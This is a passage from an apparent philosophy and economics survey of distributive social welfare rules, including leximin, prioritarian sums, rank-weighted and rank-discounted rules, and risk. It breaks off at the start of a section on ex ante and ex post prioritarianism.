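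*Maximin* makes only leximin's first comparison, between the lowest levels. It passes the ordinal test, since the lowest level is a continuous social welfare function, but unlike leximin it violates strong Pareto. It also violates separability, so it fails the additive test. For example, it ranks (54, 90, 70) above (50, 100, 70), but if Rick is at 10 instead of 70 in both, the lowest level is 10 either way and they tie.

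Leximin and maximin can both be derived using Hammond equity, an axiom named after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose a worse-off person gains, a better-off person loses, and the first remains worse off than the second. Hammond equity requires the result to be at least as good as before, however small the gain and however large the loss. Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies this axiom, anonymity and strong Pareto. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) show in *A characterization of maximin* that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity.

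If we accept Hammond equity, we cannot keep both strong Pareto and continuity. By strong Pareto, (50, 100) is better than (50, 70). By continuity, (50, 100) is also better than (50 + ε, 70) for a small enough ε. But Hammond equity makes (50 + ε, 70) at least as good as (50, 100), because the worse-off person has gained ε and the better-off person has lost 30. Someone attracted to Hammond equity therefore has to choose between ignoring everyone except the worst off and accepting that a tiny change in one person's utility can suddenly reverse the ranking.

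Leximin needs less information about well-being than the other rules. It compares only levels of well-being, so replacing everyone's well-being with its square root leaves the ranking unchanged, and the dispute about the right scale doesn't arise. Sakamoto and Mori (2020), in *A Class of Acceptable and Practical Social Welfare Functions with Variable Populations*, recommend a version of leximin for cases where we can compare only levels between people.

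### Separable but not continuous

Another way to apply leximin is to find the lowest level at which two distributions have different numbers of people. The distribution with fewer people at that level is better, because when people are ordered from worst off to best off, it has someone at a higher level in the first position where the two distributions differ. Frisch, Hnich and colleagues (2009), in *Filtering Algorithms for the Multiset Ordering Constraint*, prove this equivalence for whole-number levels in the mirror-image ranking, which starts from the highest level. The equivalence holds for any levels, since a finite population occupies only finitely many of them.

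Leximin satisfies separability because an unaffected person adds one to the count at the same level in both distributions, which doesn't change the lowest level at which the counts differ. It also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle. After a Pigou–Dalton transfer, the lowest level whose count changes is the one the worse-off person leaves, and that level now has one person fewer.

Leximin is separable but not continuous. It ranks (50, 100) above (50, 70), but lowering both people in the first distribution by any ε > 0, however small, makes it worse than the second, because its worst-off person is then at 50 − ε. The theorem that guarantees an additive representation requires both separability and continuity, so it doesn't apply to leximin. It also doesn't apply to a rank-weighted rule, which is continuous but not separable.

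A discontinuous ranking can still have a utility function. Suppose we rank distributions by total well-being plus a bonus of 10 for each person at 50 or above. The distribution (50, 0) scores 60 and beats (30, 25), which scores 55. If the first person drops to just below 50, the bonus disappears and the ranking reverses. The ranking is therefore discontinuous, but its formula is a utility function, and even a sum over people. Showing that leximin is discontinuous is therefore not enough to show that it fails the ordinal test.

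### Why no real-valued function represents leximin

Under leximin, unequal distributions have no equally distributed equivalent, which is a first sign that leximin may have no utility function. For example, (20, 80) is better than (20, 20) but worse than any equal distribution at a level above 20, even 20.001, so no equal distribution is exactly as good as (20, 80).

Now suppose, for contradiction, that some function W represents leximin for two people whose well-being can be any real number. For every real number r, the distribution (r, r + 1) is worse than (r, r + 2), so

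W(r, r + 1) < W(r, r + 2)

The values of W therefore leave an interval between these two numbers. Take any higher level s. Since s is above r, (s, s + 1) is better than (r, r + 2), so

W(r, r + 2) < W(s, s + 1)

The interval for s thus lies above the interval for r, so no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Picking one from each interval would give us a different rational number for every real number r. This is impossible, because we can arrange the rational numbers in a list that reaches each one after finitely many steps, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list contains all the real numbers. So W does not exist.

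The proof works for any W, even one with jumps or other irregularities. With more than two people, we can put everyone else at r + 2 in both distributions. The proof also works if well-being is bounded. If levels run only from 0 to 1, for example, we can use (r, ¾) and (r, 1) for every r below ½.

*The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler 2020) credits Debreu with the classic 1954 proof that no utility function represents the preferences of a consumer who compares bundles of goods by the first good and uses the second only to break ties. Leximin ranks distributions the same way if we consider only those in which Able is never better off than Baker.

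The result depends on how leximin's distinctions are arranged, not on how many there are. Cantor found ways to assign a different real number to every pair of real numbers, and Mandler describes rankings without ties that have utility functions. By a theorem that Mandler attributes to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu, a ranking has a utility function exactly when there is a countable set of landmarks such that, whenever one option is better than another, some landmark is no better than the first and no worse than the second. For the utilitarian ranking, equal distributions at rational levels can serve as the landmarks. Under leximin, a landmark between (r, r + 1) and (r, r + 2) must have its worst-off person at exactly r, so we would need at least one landmark for every real number, which is more than a countable set can contain.

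### When well-being comes in steps

The result depends on well-being varying continuously. If n people can each be only at whole-number levels from 0 to m, leximin is the ranking by the prioritarian sum with

g(w) = −(n + 1)^(m − w)

For two people and levels 0, 1 and 2, this gives g(0) = −9, g(1) = −3 and g(2) = −1. From worst to best, the possible distributions are:

| Distribution | People at 0, 1 and 2 | Score |
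|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | −18 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | −12 |
| (0, 2) | 1, 0, 1 | −10 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 2, 0 | −6 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 1, 1 | −4 |
| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 2 | −2 |

The formula works because it turns the counts into the digits of a number. With nine people the base is 10, so we can read the digits directly. If levels run from 0 to 3, and there are two people at 0, three at 1, none at 2 and four at 3, the score is −2304. The first digit that differs determines which of two scores is higher, just as the lowest level with different counts determines the ranking under leximin. Each count must fit in a single digit, and in base n + 1 it always does.

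This g is strictly concave. In the two-person example it rises by 6 from level 0 to level 1 and by only 2 from level 1 to level 2. It is a Kolm–Pollak function multiplied by a positive constant, with α equal to the natural logarithm of n + 1, or about 1.1 for two people. If the steps are smaller than 1, we divide α by the step size. With steps of a hundredth, α is about 110, and it grows without limit as the steps shrink towards zero.

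*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) cites Ronald Yager's proposal to represent leximin by a rank-weighted average when there is a minimum difference between possible levels. In the two-person example, weights of 3 for the lower level and 1 for the higher give scores of 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, in the same order as the table. On this grid, a prioritarian sum and a rank-weighted rule can therefore produce the same ranking.

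If well-being can take only rational values, the possible distributions form a countable list, and every social ranking of them, including leximin, has a utility function. We can construct one by taking the distributions one at a time and giving each a number that puts it in the right place among those before it. This always works because there is another number between any two.

But no sum represents leximin on the fractions. For any levels r < s < t, (r, t) is worse than (s, s), so g(r) + g(t) < 2g(s), and therefore

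g(t) − g(s) < g(s) − g(r)

Every step up between levels 0 and 1, however small, must then add more to the score than the rise from 1 to 2. We can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into as many steps as we like, so g(1) − g(0) would have to be larger than any finite number. Leximin on the fractions therefore passes the ordinal test and satisfies separability, but fails the additive test.

Whether leximin has a utility function therefore depends on what well-being is like. If there is a smallest difference that matters to anyone, leximin is a form of prioritarianism with very steep priority. Any actual data set also has a smallest difference, because it records levels to a fixed number of decimal places. The scores can become unmanageably large, though, running to about 600 digits for a million people and whole-number levels from 0 to 100.

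### Leximin as a limit of prioritarian sums

Atkinson sums approach leximin as γ grows, even when well-being varies continuously, and the Kolm–Pollak family makes it easy to see why. Compare (50, 100) with (50 + d, 50 + d) for a small positive d. Leximin ranks the second higher. The Kolm–Pollak sum also ranks it higher once α exceeds roughly 0.69/d, which is 0.69 when d is 1 and 69 when d is 0.01. As with γ, no single α is large enough for every pair, because d can be as small as we like.

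As α grows, the rankings approach leximin, but the scores do not converge to a function that represents it. With α = 0.1, the equally distributed equivalent of (50, 100) is 56.9, and that of (50, 70) is 55.7. With α = 1, both are about 50.69, and the first is higher by only two billionths. As α grows further, both approach 50, the level of the worst-off person. The limit of these functions therefore represents maximin, and it gives (50, 100) and (50, 70) the same score.

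Bosmans (2006), in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion*, attributes the general result to Hammond, Jack Meyer and Peter Lambert, who obtained leximin as the limit of separable social welfare functions as aversion to inequality increases. Bosmans shows that without separability there is no single limit, only a class of rankings that all put the worst off first when the worst-off levels differ but can rank other cases differently.

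Suppose a rank-weighted rule gives three people, from worst off to best off, weights of k, 2 and 1, and let k grow. In the limit, the rule compares the worst off first and breaks ties by adding twice the middle level to the top level. It then ranks (50, 60, 110) above (50, 70, 80), by 230 to 220, while leximin ranks them the other way round. To reach leximin, every weight must grow without limit relative to the next one, as weights of 1, β and β² do when β approaches zero. Asheim and Zuber (2012), in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, prove a corresponding result for infinitely many generations.

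### Comparing several numbers in order

Even when no single utility function can represent leximin, an ordered list of numbers can. For n people, the list contains n numbers, from the lowest utility level to the highest, and we compare two lists at the first entry where they differ. The economist John Chipman showed in 1960 that every complete and transitive ranking can be represented by an ordered list of utility functions, though the list may have to be infinite.

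We can also combine the entries into one score if we allow numbers other than the reals. Let ε be a positive number smaller than every positive real number. For two people whose levels are real numbers, the lower level plus ε times the higher level ranks distributions exactly as leximin does, because a difference in the higher level, once multiplied by ε, is too small to make up for any difference in the lower one. Rizza studies utility functions whose values lie in number systems with such infinitely small quantities. They keep the form of a utility function but give up the property of real numbers that enough copies of any small positive quantity add up to more than any large one.

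People usually find a leximin-best option by optimising in stages. In a common algorithm that Hartman and colleagues describe, the first stage finds the highest level that everyone can reach together. The algorithm then fixes at that level anyone who cannot rise further without pushing someone else below it, and repeats the procedure for the rest. The algorithm can fail when its calculations are inexact. Suppose two people share one unit, so the best division is (0.5, 0.5). If the first stage returns 0.49, each person could still rise to 0.51, so the algorithm fixes nobody and may never stop.

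Small errors can also change which option looks best, because leximin is not continuous. Suppose leximin ranks (1, 2, 3) best among the available distributions, which include (0.9, 1000, 1000). A planner who tolerates an error of 10 per cent in the lowest level might choose either. Hartman and colleagues define approximate leximin so that both are acceptable but (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) is not, because it has the same loss at the bottom as (0.9, 1000, 1000) without the gains that this loss makes possible.

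A list can also limit absolute priority to the comparisons where it seems appropriate. In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) propose a "lexitarian" rule with several functions, u₁, u₂ and so on. The planner adds up u₁ over everyone and chooses the option with the larger total. She compares the totals of u₂ only if the totals of u₁ are equal. For instance, u₁ might measure nutrition and u₂ the value of space trips. The planner can then weigh one person's food against another's, even taking a little from the poorest to feed many others, without ever trading food for space trips.

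The theory describes a population by how many people occupy each "position", such as being well fed. Two positions are comparable if enough people in either one are at least as good as one person in the other. Rusonik and colleagues assume that the ranking is complete and transitive, that adding the same people to two populations never changes how they compare, and that any population is at least as good as none. Their last axiom rules out infinitely large differences in value, but only among comparable positions. They prove that these axioms hold exactly when we can sort positions into ordered classes and give each position a non-negative number, so that the better population is the one with the higher total in the first class where their totals differ. Within each class, the numbers are unique up to a positive factor, and the rule never compares numbers from different classes.

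Leximin fits this scheme if the functions record who is above each level. With levels 0, 1 and 2, we first count the people above 0 and then the people above 1. The distribution (0, 2) gives the counts 1 and 1, while (1, 1) gives 2 and 0, so (1, 1) is better because its first count is higher. When well-being varies continuously, there are infinitely many levels to check, so Rusonik and colleagues use an infinite hierarchy of functions to recover leximin.

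One worry is that later entries on a list will hardly ever matter, because exact ties in the earlier ones are rare. Rusonik and colleagues reply that we can measure the satisfaction of needs only up to just-noticeable differences, so a government may fund an opera if the cost makes no noticeable difference to nutrition. A defender of leximin could give the same reply and round everyone's level to the nearest noticeable step. Ties among the worst off would then be common, and leximin would also have a utility function, because rounding puts well-being on a grid.

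## Whether a person's relative position should matter

A social ranking can be represented as a sum with one term per person only if it satisfies separability, which rank-weighted rules violate. Whether we should accept separability is a moral question about whether Rick's level of utility should affect which option is better when the choice affects only Able and Baker.

### Reasons to ignore unaffected people

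Parfit gave the best-known argument for separability in *Reasons and Persons*, as an objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because the better their lives were, the more likely the child is to lower the average of all lives ever lived. Parfit thought that research on ancient Egypt was obviously irrelevant to whether to have children.

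The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to populations of fixed size. Suppose Rick is an ancient Egyptian and Able and Baker are alive today. With rank weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, giving Able 54 and Baker 90 is better than giving them 50 and 100 if Rick's level was between 52 and 92, and worse if it was outside that range. A planner would therefore have to find out how well off Rick was to choose between the two policies, even though neither can affect him.

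The argument is persuasive partly because Rick is remote. If he lived next door, his level would seem less obviously irrelevant. A defender of rank weights could therefore rank people only within a society, but would then have to say where each society ends, and the answer would affect which policies are better.

Separability also makes deliberation easier. If it extends to prospects, a planner can ignore everyone the choice is certain not to affect. Under a rank-weighted rule, she needs to know how many unaffected people rank below, between and above those affected. A survey could provide these numbers for the living population of a country, but not for everyone who will ever live. Still, a correct rule might be hard to apply, so convenience is weak evidence for separability.

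Adler gives a more fundamental argument for separability, based on people's claims to outcomes. If Jia is better off in one outcome than in another, she has a claim to the first. The strength of her claim plausibly depends on how much she would gain and how well off she is to begin with. Rejecting separability makes it also depend on how her level compares with the levels of people who have nothing at stake. Adler finds it hard to see why this should matter. Other people's wealth may harm Jia, for instance by leaving her powerless, but her own well-being number already includes that harm.

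### Broome's four distributions

Broome has an example that suggests a reason. He modelled it on Allais's gambles, with people in place of tickets. Here is a version with three people:

| Distribution | Able | Baker | Rick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 44 | 20 | 74 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| D | 10 | 44 | 5 | 59 |

Someone might judge that A is better than B but D is better than C. Everyone is equal in A, and perfect equality may be worth more than the 14 extra units in B. C is already unequal because Rick is at 5 in both C and D, so the 14 extra units in D may matter more. Separability rules out this combination, since Rick's level is the same within each pair. Rank weights of 3, 2 and 1 produce these judgements, ranking A above B by 120 to 114 and D above C by 79 to 75.

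In Allais's case, a defender of independence can say that only one ticket will be drawn, so what would have happened on the other tickets cannot make the actual result better or worse. Separability between people can't be defended in the same way, because Able, Baker and Rick all exist and their lives are all part of the outcome. Someone who accepts independence for prospects therefore still needs a separate argument for separability between people.

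A prioritarian will say that Able's being at 10 is exactly as bad in D as in B. That is true if the only thing wrong with B is how badly Able's life goes. Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about whether anything else is wrong with B, so the example is unlikely to convert anyone who sees no value in equality.

### Relative prioritarianism

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends rank-weighted rules from three commitments that she shares with Parfit's followers: a person's well-being does not fall merely because someone else has more, the less spread-out of two distributions with the same total is better, and relations between people, such as equality, have no value in themselves. Philosophers usually take these commitments to support a sum of g(w), which Buchak calls *absolute prioritarianism* because priority depends on a person's absolute level. She calls her alternative *relative prioritarianism*.

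Her case rests on a distinction between how good a part is and how much it counts towards the whole. Two engineers may agree about the strength of every link in a chain, yet disagree about whether the chain's strength is the average strength of its links or the strength of the weakest. If it is the strength of the weakest, a link's position relative to the others determines how much it counts, but no link becomes weaker because its neighbour is stronger. Evenness is not a separate component of the chain's strength either, although a chain with more even links will tend to be stronger than another with the same average.

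An absolute prioritarian holds that a unit of well-being has less moral value at 100 than at 10, and gives everyone's moral value the same weight. A relative prioritarian holds that the unit has the same moral value at both levels, but gives it less weight the better off the person is relative to others. On the relative view, when Rick falls from 70 to 10, Able's life at 50 keeps its moral value but counts for less in the good of the three people, because Able is now better off than Rick.

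Judging a chain by its weakest link corresponds to maximin, which ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. Buchak's view is less extreme. She compares it to scoring a long jumper by two thirds of the best jump plus one third of the second best.

Why should the worse off count for more? Buchak holds that there is a conceptual link between how good a society is and how its members fare, and that the link to its worse-off members is stronger. This is the least persuasive step. A chain breaks at its weakest link because the same load passes through all of them, and she offers no comparable mechanism for a society. Someone who does not already share the judgement gets little help from the analogy. (Her separate argument from a veil of ignorance depends on a theory of risk.)

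Relative prioritarianism avoids some difficulties of the prioritarian sum. If Ann is the only person in the world, it gives a benevolent stranger as much reason to raise her well-being from 200 to 300 as from 100 to 200, which matches her own reasons. It also needs no zero point for well-being. Buchak argues that we can recover both the weights and people's well-being from the rule's ranking of distributions, whereas the ranking given by a prioritarian sum reveals only g(w). This is because the yardstick method for recovering g, when applied to a rank-weighted rule, yields well-being itself, as long as nobody changes rank during the measurement.

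But this assumes that the ranking comes from a purely rank-weighted rule. Buchak also describes a "hybrid" view, which applies a concave function g to well-being w before weighting by rank. If we cannot rule that view out in advance, the yardstick may again measure g(w), which would reopen the dispute about rescaling.

Buchak offers the hybrid to people who think that absolute deprivation matters in its own right, and so that it is more important to help someone who is constantly hungry, however others fare. She replies that a daily sandwich does a hungry person more good. A fair test would compare the sandwich with an equally large benefit to the same person when they have enough to eat, a low-paid job and a minor ailment. That benefit might have to be a cure and a drastic pay rise. If the benefits are equal and nobody else is involved, she finds it hard to believe that helping the person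 when they are hungry matters more.

Buchak also borrows the philosopher Larry Temkin's observation that poor Americans are well off by historical standards, so our concern for them must come from how they fare compared with others in their society. But if we rank everyone who has ever lived, poor Americans come out near the top, and her rule gives them little weight. Temkin's example supports ranking people within a society, which again raises the problem of where to draw that society's borders.

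### Egalitarianism under another name

An obvious objection is that Buchak has redescribed egalitarianism. Halving the weights 3, 2 and 1 does not affect the ranking, and the halved score equals total well-being minus half the gap between the best off and the worst off. For (50, 100, 70), the halved score is 220 − 25 = 195. An egalitarian who subtracts half the gap from the total therefore ranks every pair of distributions as the relative prioritarian does. Philosophers who define egalitarian rankings by their violation of separability would classify both rankings as egalitarian.

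Buchak replies that two people can accept the same ranking for different reasons, and that different reasons invite different objections. One such objection is Parfit's *levelling down objection*. Suppose some misfortune turns (50, 100, 70) into (50, 50, 50). Nobody gains, but anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the change is an improvement in one respect, which many people find absurd. A relative prioritarian can say that the change makes two people worse off and improves nothing. Buchak therefore separates "philosophical" egalitarians, who value equality, from "formal" egalitarians, who merely deny separability, and considers herself only a formal egalitarian.

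Parfit's followers are poorly placed to reject this reply, because the decomposition into total well-being and inequality applies to their ranking too.

A more serious problem arises from Parfit's "divided world", in which two groups of people do not know about each other. Suppose Able and Baker have never heard of Rick. It is hard to see how his level could affect which option is better for them. Buchak answers that it doesn't, because overall good is always the good of some particular group. If the worse-off of two people has a weight of 2 and the better-off a weight of 1, (50, 100) is better for Able and Baker than (54, 90), by 200 to 198, whatever Rick's level. With Rick at 70, the second option is better for the group of three. Buchak compares this to conflicts between the good of one's family and the good of one's country. In those conflicts, however, someone outside the family loses,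 whereas here the first option is better for the pair and makes no difference to Rick, yet is worse for the three together.

Buchak mentions, as one view about how to act, that a planner could consider only the people a choice affects, but this view can rank options in a cycle. Suppose the options for Able, Baker and Rick are x = (50, 100, 70), y = (40, 125, 70) and z = (50, 125, 55), and that the utility of the worse-off of the two people affected counts twice. The choice between x and y affects only Able and Baker, and y is better for them by 205 to 200. The choice between y and z affects only Able and Rick, and z is better for them by 155 to 150. The choice between z and x affects only Baker and Rick, and x is better for them by 240 to 235. So y ranks above x, z above y, and x above z, and no real-valued function can represent that ranking.

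Broome and the economist Marc Fleurbaey disagree about whether egalitarians and prioritarians must rank alternatives differently. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, associates prioritarianism with an additively separable value function and egalitarianism with a non-separable one. He describes two alternatives, G and H, where egalitarians must prefer G and prioritarians must find the two equally good. For example, G could put two people both at 80 if a coin lands heads and both at 20 if it lands tails, while H puts one at 80 and the other at 20, with the coin deciding who gets which. The expected sum of square roots is 13.42 in both, but only G guarantees equality.

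Fleurbaey replies that we should distinguish the reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself. Someone can value equality and accept separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank everything the same way. The decomposition shows he is right about distributions without risk. But the coin toss shows that people who agree about all sure distributions can still disagree about prospects. An egalitarian who maximises the expected equally distributed equivalent prefers G by 50 to 45, even if she ranks sure distributions by the sum of square roots. She could instead maximise the expected sum of square roots and agree with the prioritarian, but Broome could then fairly ask what remains of her concern for equality.

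### Rank weights for large populations

Leximin and prioritarian sums both have implications that are hard to accept when many people are involved. Suppose Darsh and everyone in some group have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also has occasional tension headaches. One pill could either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone in the group of the illness. Leximin gives the pill to Darsh, however large the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this implausible even when the group is only one person.

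A prioritarian sum has the opposite problem. If g(w) is −1/w, lowering one person from 10 to 5 reduces the sum by 0.1, while raising someone from 100 to 100.01 increases it by about a millionth. So roughly 100,000 people's barely noticeable gains can outweigh halving the well-being of someone very badly off. Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, calls this problem "Numbers Win", following Adler, and argues that prioritarians who accept separability must accept either Numbers Win or the absolute priority of leximin.

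*Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* describes a similar dilemma for anonymous rules that are *replication invariant*, meaning that replacing each person with the same number of copies never changes a ranking. Under such rules, either a single worst-off person dictates the ranking or sufficiently many better-off people do. A rule can avoid this dilemma by giving up replication invariance.

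Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, work out such a rule for populations of any size. It gives a distribution the score

W = β[g(w₍₁₎) − g(c)] + β²[g(w₍₂₎) − g(c)] + … + βⁿ[g(w₍ₙ₎) − g(c)]

where places run from the worst off upward, g is continuous and increasing, and the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. The level c, which cannot be negative, matters only when population size varies. For a fixed population this is a rank-weighted rule, applied to g(w), whose weights shrink by the same proportion at each step. Asheim and Zuber do not require g to be concave, because the falling weights already favour the worse off.

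They derive the rule from seven axioms. Three require a complete and transitive ranking, continuity for each population size, and a combination of anonymity and strong Pareto. Two others replace separability. One requires that the ranking of two equally large populations stay the same when someone at least as well off as everyone in them is added to both. The other requires the same when the added person is at most as well off as everyone in the two populations, whatever their sizes.

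By Ebert's theorem, the score is then a sum with a separate function for each place. Adding a person at the bottom moves everyone else up one place without changing any comparison, so the functions from the second place onwards must give the same ranking as those from the first place onwards. Since additive representations are unique up to scale and constants, each function must be β times the one before.

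The sixth axiom says that there is a critical level c, such that adding a person at c makes no difference if nobody is above c. The seventh requires that, whenever one population is better than another, there is some level z such that arbitrarily large populations with everyone at z fall between the two. β must therefore be less than 1, because otherwise the score would rise or fall without limit as people were added at any level other than c.

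These axioms limit the Egyptology problem. How a loss to Able compares with a gain to Baker depends only on how many people rank between them. Rick doesn't affect the comparison if he is worse off than both or better off than both. If he ranks between them, Able's priority over Baker rises from 1/β to 1/β², so an archaeologist's findings could still matter.

Suppose β = 0.9 and g is linear. The weights are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and their sum stays below 9 however many people there are. The seven worst off have a combined weight of about 4.70, which leaves less than 4.31 for everyone above them. A loss of one unit for each of those seven therefore outweighs a gain of one unit for each of the others, even if there are billions of them. A gain of two units for each of the others would outweigh the loss if the population were large enough.

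To compare the rules, suppose each generation is one person, all are equally well off, and the present one can make a sacrifice that benefits every later one equally. Under a utilitarian or prioritarian sum, the sacrifice is an improvement if there are enough later generations, however small the benefit to each. Under leximin, it is never an improvement. Under the rank-discounted rule with β = 0.9 and a linear g, it is an improvement only if each later generation gains more than a ninth of what the present one gives up, and there are enough of them.

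As β approaches 1, the rule approaches an unweighted sum of g(w), known as generalized utilitarianism, which is prioritarian if g is strictly concave. As β approaches 0, it approaches leximin. With β = 0.9, the rule is close to leximin in practice for large populations. If 100 unaffected people lie between Darsh and the group he competes with, their weights differ by a factor of more than 40,000. For the worst-off billion people to have about half the total weight in an unlimited population, β must differ from 1 by less than a billionth.

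A commenter on the online forum LessWrong recalls a similar formula from a paper, in reply to a post arguing that utilitarianism and prioritarianism are not meaningfully different. The formula multiplies each person's utility by a^(−s), where s is the person's rank. The commenter writes that with a below 1, a finite number of badly off beings can outweigh any number of better-off ones. But a^(−s) grows as s grows, so this is true only if we count ranks from the best off downward. If we count from the worst off upward, as Asheim and Zuber do, the formula gives more weight to people who are better off. If we count from the best off, the formula gives the same ranking as Asheim and Zuber's rule with β = a and a linear g when population size is fixed, but the two rules differ when it varies.

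### Adding people

Parfit's *Repugnant Conclusion* is the claim that, for any population with excellent lives, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Let 0 be the level of a life neither worth living nor worth not living. If c is also 0, a utilitarian or prioritarian sum implies the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough small positive terms can exceed any total. If c is positive, each life that is worth living but below c lowers the score, so the sum implies what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the *Very Sadistic Conclusion*: for any population with terrible lives, some population with lives worth living would be worse.

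The rank-discounted rule avoids both because its total weight is bounded. With β = 0.9, c = 0 and a linear g, any number of people at level 1 together score less than 9, while a single person at 100 scores 90. In the LessWrong formula, with ranks counted from the top, the weights grow without limit as the population grows, and 24 people at level 1 score higher than one person at 100.

With bounded weight, adding a life that is worth living and harms nobody can make the outcome worse. If a second person at level 1 joins the person at 100, the score falls from 90 to 81.9, because the newcomer takes the first place and pushes the other person into the second. The score falls unless the newcomer is at 10 or above. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that this violates what population ethicists call the Mere Addition Principle, and note that adding people at a very low level may increase inequality.

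The rule also violates replication invariance. With the same β and g, (9, 22) is better than (10, 20). But if we replace each person with seven copies, (10, 20) becomes better, because the better-off group now has less than half the weight of the worse-off group. As the number of copies grows, every such comparison eventually agrees with leximin. The ranking can therefore depend on whom we include. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* proposes counting everyone who will ever live, so the planner needs to estimate how long humanity will last.

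### Limiting the value of large benefits

Nojoumian keeps separability and looks for a weaker restriction on trade-offs. "Large Benefits Win" is the claim that any harm to a badly off person can be outweighed by a large enough benefit to a fixed group of others. *Bounded prioritarianism* avoids this conclusion by using a g with an upper limit. The Kolm–Pollak functions and the Atkinson functions with γ above 1 have such a limit. An upper limit on g also capped the acceptable loss in the earlier thought experiment about an unlimited gain.

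The bound applies to each person's value, so small gains to many people can still outweigh a severe loss, as 100,000 tiny gains did in the example with the bounded function −1/w. The rank-discounted rule with a linear g prevents large numbers of small gains from outweighing a severe loss, but it does not prevent large benefits from doing so. With a bounded g, the rank-discounted rule prevents both, but it is not separable.

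Nojoumian supports the bound with a result from *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2023). Suppose a prioritarian's ranking stays the same when everyone's well-being is doubled, and she thinks that a 1 per cent gain to one person cannot outweigh a 0.9 per cent loss to another at the same level. Then no benefit to one group, however large the benefit, can outweigh a 10 per cent loss to another group of the same size. In the Atkinson family, the modest first judgement requires γ to be about 11.

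Nebel and Stefánsson present this as a dilemma, since reasonable caution about small stakes leads to unreasonable caution about large ones. Nojoumian treats the same implication as evidence that we should not let large benefits outweigh the loss. The example gives more support to the dilemma, because a bound may be attractive when the loss is catastrophic, but the result also covers a 10 per cent loss to someone very well off, which is not catastrophic.

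Nebel and Stefánsson argue that a widely held family of egalitarian theories faces even more forceful dilemmas. Geometric weights show how priority can build up across ranks. With β = 0.9, each person's weight is 0.9 times that of the person one place below. A loss of 9 units to one person then exactly offsets a gain of 10 to the person one place higher, which seems moderate. But a gain of 100 to someone 44 places higher cannot make up for a loss of 1 to the lower-ranked person.

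### Priority that depends on overall welfare

All these rules keep the same g or the same weights whether society is doing well or badly. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) lets the priority given to the worst off vary with aggregate welfare. Its main motivation is medical triage, where guidelines often prioritize the sickest patients in normal times but saving the most lives in a crisis.

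A rule that switches between maximising the average and maximising the minimum can contradict itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and a ventilator would double either one's chance. Giving it to the stronger patient yields (0.1, 1), with an average of 0.55. Giving it to the weaker patient yields (0.2, 0.5), with a minimum of 0.2. Suppose the planner counts welfare below 0.4 as a crisis, and maximises the average in a crisis and the minimum otherwise. If she assumes there is a crisis, she helps the stronger patient, and welfare is the average, 0.55, which is too high to be a crisis. If she assumes there is no crisis, she helps the weaker patient, and welfare is the minimum, 0.2, which is low enough to be a crisis.

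Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the welfare level that selects the weights to equal the welfare level that those weights produce. In their simplest illustration, with levels between 0 and 1, welfare v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum

so v = average/(1 + average − minimum). The ventilator then goes to the stronger patient, by 0.38 to 0.30. At low levels of welfare the average dominates, and at high levels the minimum matters more. For example, (0.1, 0.3) is better than 0.18 for everyone, but if we triple all the numbers, equality is better.

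In the general version of these rules, each welfare level has a set of weights on people, and this set grows as welfare rises. The score uses whichever weights in the set give the lowest total. The key axiom, *increasing inequality aversion*, requires that if an unequal distribution is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's level shrinks in the same proportion. This axiom characterises the family when combined with continuity, a form of Pareto and two conditions on mixing distributions. The welfare level is also the equally distributed equivalent, so these rules pass the ordinal test.

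Triage practice is weaker evidence for such a rule than it first appears. When there are too few ventilators to treat all the weakest patients, the planner cannot raise the minimum, so even a fixed mixture of average and minimum utility favours the patients who benefit most. When there are nearly enough ventilators for everyone, the same mixture favours the weakest. The number of ventilators can therefore explain the switch without any change in the planner's aversion to inequality.

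Echenique and colleagues also characterise the reverse pattern, in which priority to the worst off increases as welfare falls. They cite Indonesia's response to the 1997 financial crisis, when the government directed scholarships to the poorest students. Someone who thinks inequality matters most when people are poor will prefer this version.

Under both versions, the level of a person unaffected by a choice can change which option is better, even if that person's rank stays the same. Under the simple formula, with Rick at 0.7, levels of (0.2, 0.6) for Able and Baker are slightly better than (0.3, 0.3). With Rick at 0.9, they are slightly worse, because his higher level raises overall welfare and with it the priority of the worst off. A rank-weighted rule could not reverse the ranking in this way, because Rick is the best off throughout and would always get the same weight.

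## Prioritarian rules under risk

The rules so far rank distributions that are certain to occur, but planners usually have to choose between prospects. A prioritarian who has chosen g must still decide whether to apply it before or after taking expectations, and only some ways of applying it amount to maximising an expected utility.

We first assume the Bernoulli premise, under which a prospect is better for a person when it gives them higher expected well-being. This sets aside people's own attitudes to risk.

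### Three methods

Write pₛ for the probability of state s and wᵢ(s) for person i's well-being in that state. *Ex post* prioritarianism works out the prioritarian sum in each state and takes its expected value:

V = Σₛ pₛ[g(w₁(s)) + … + g(wₙ(s))]

*Ex ante* prioritarianism works out each person's expected well-being first, and then applies g to the results:

V = g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ])

The third method takes the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent:

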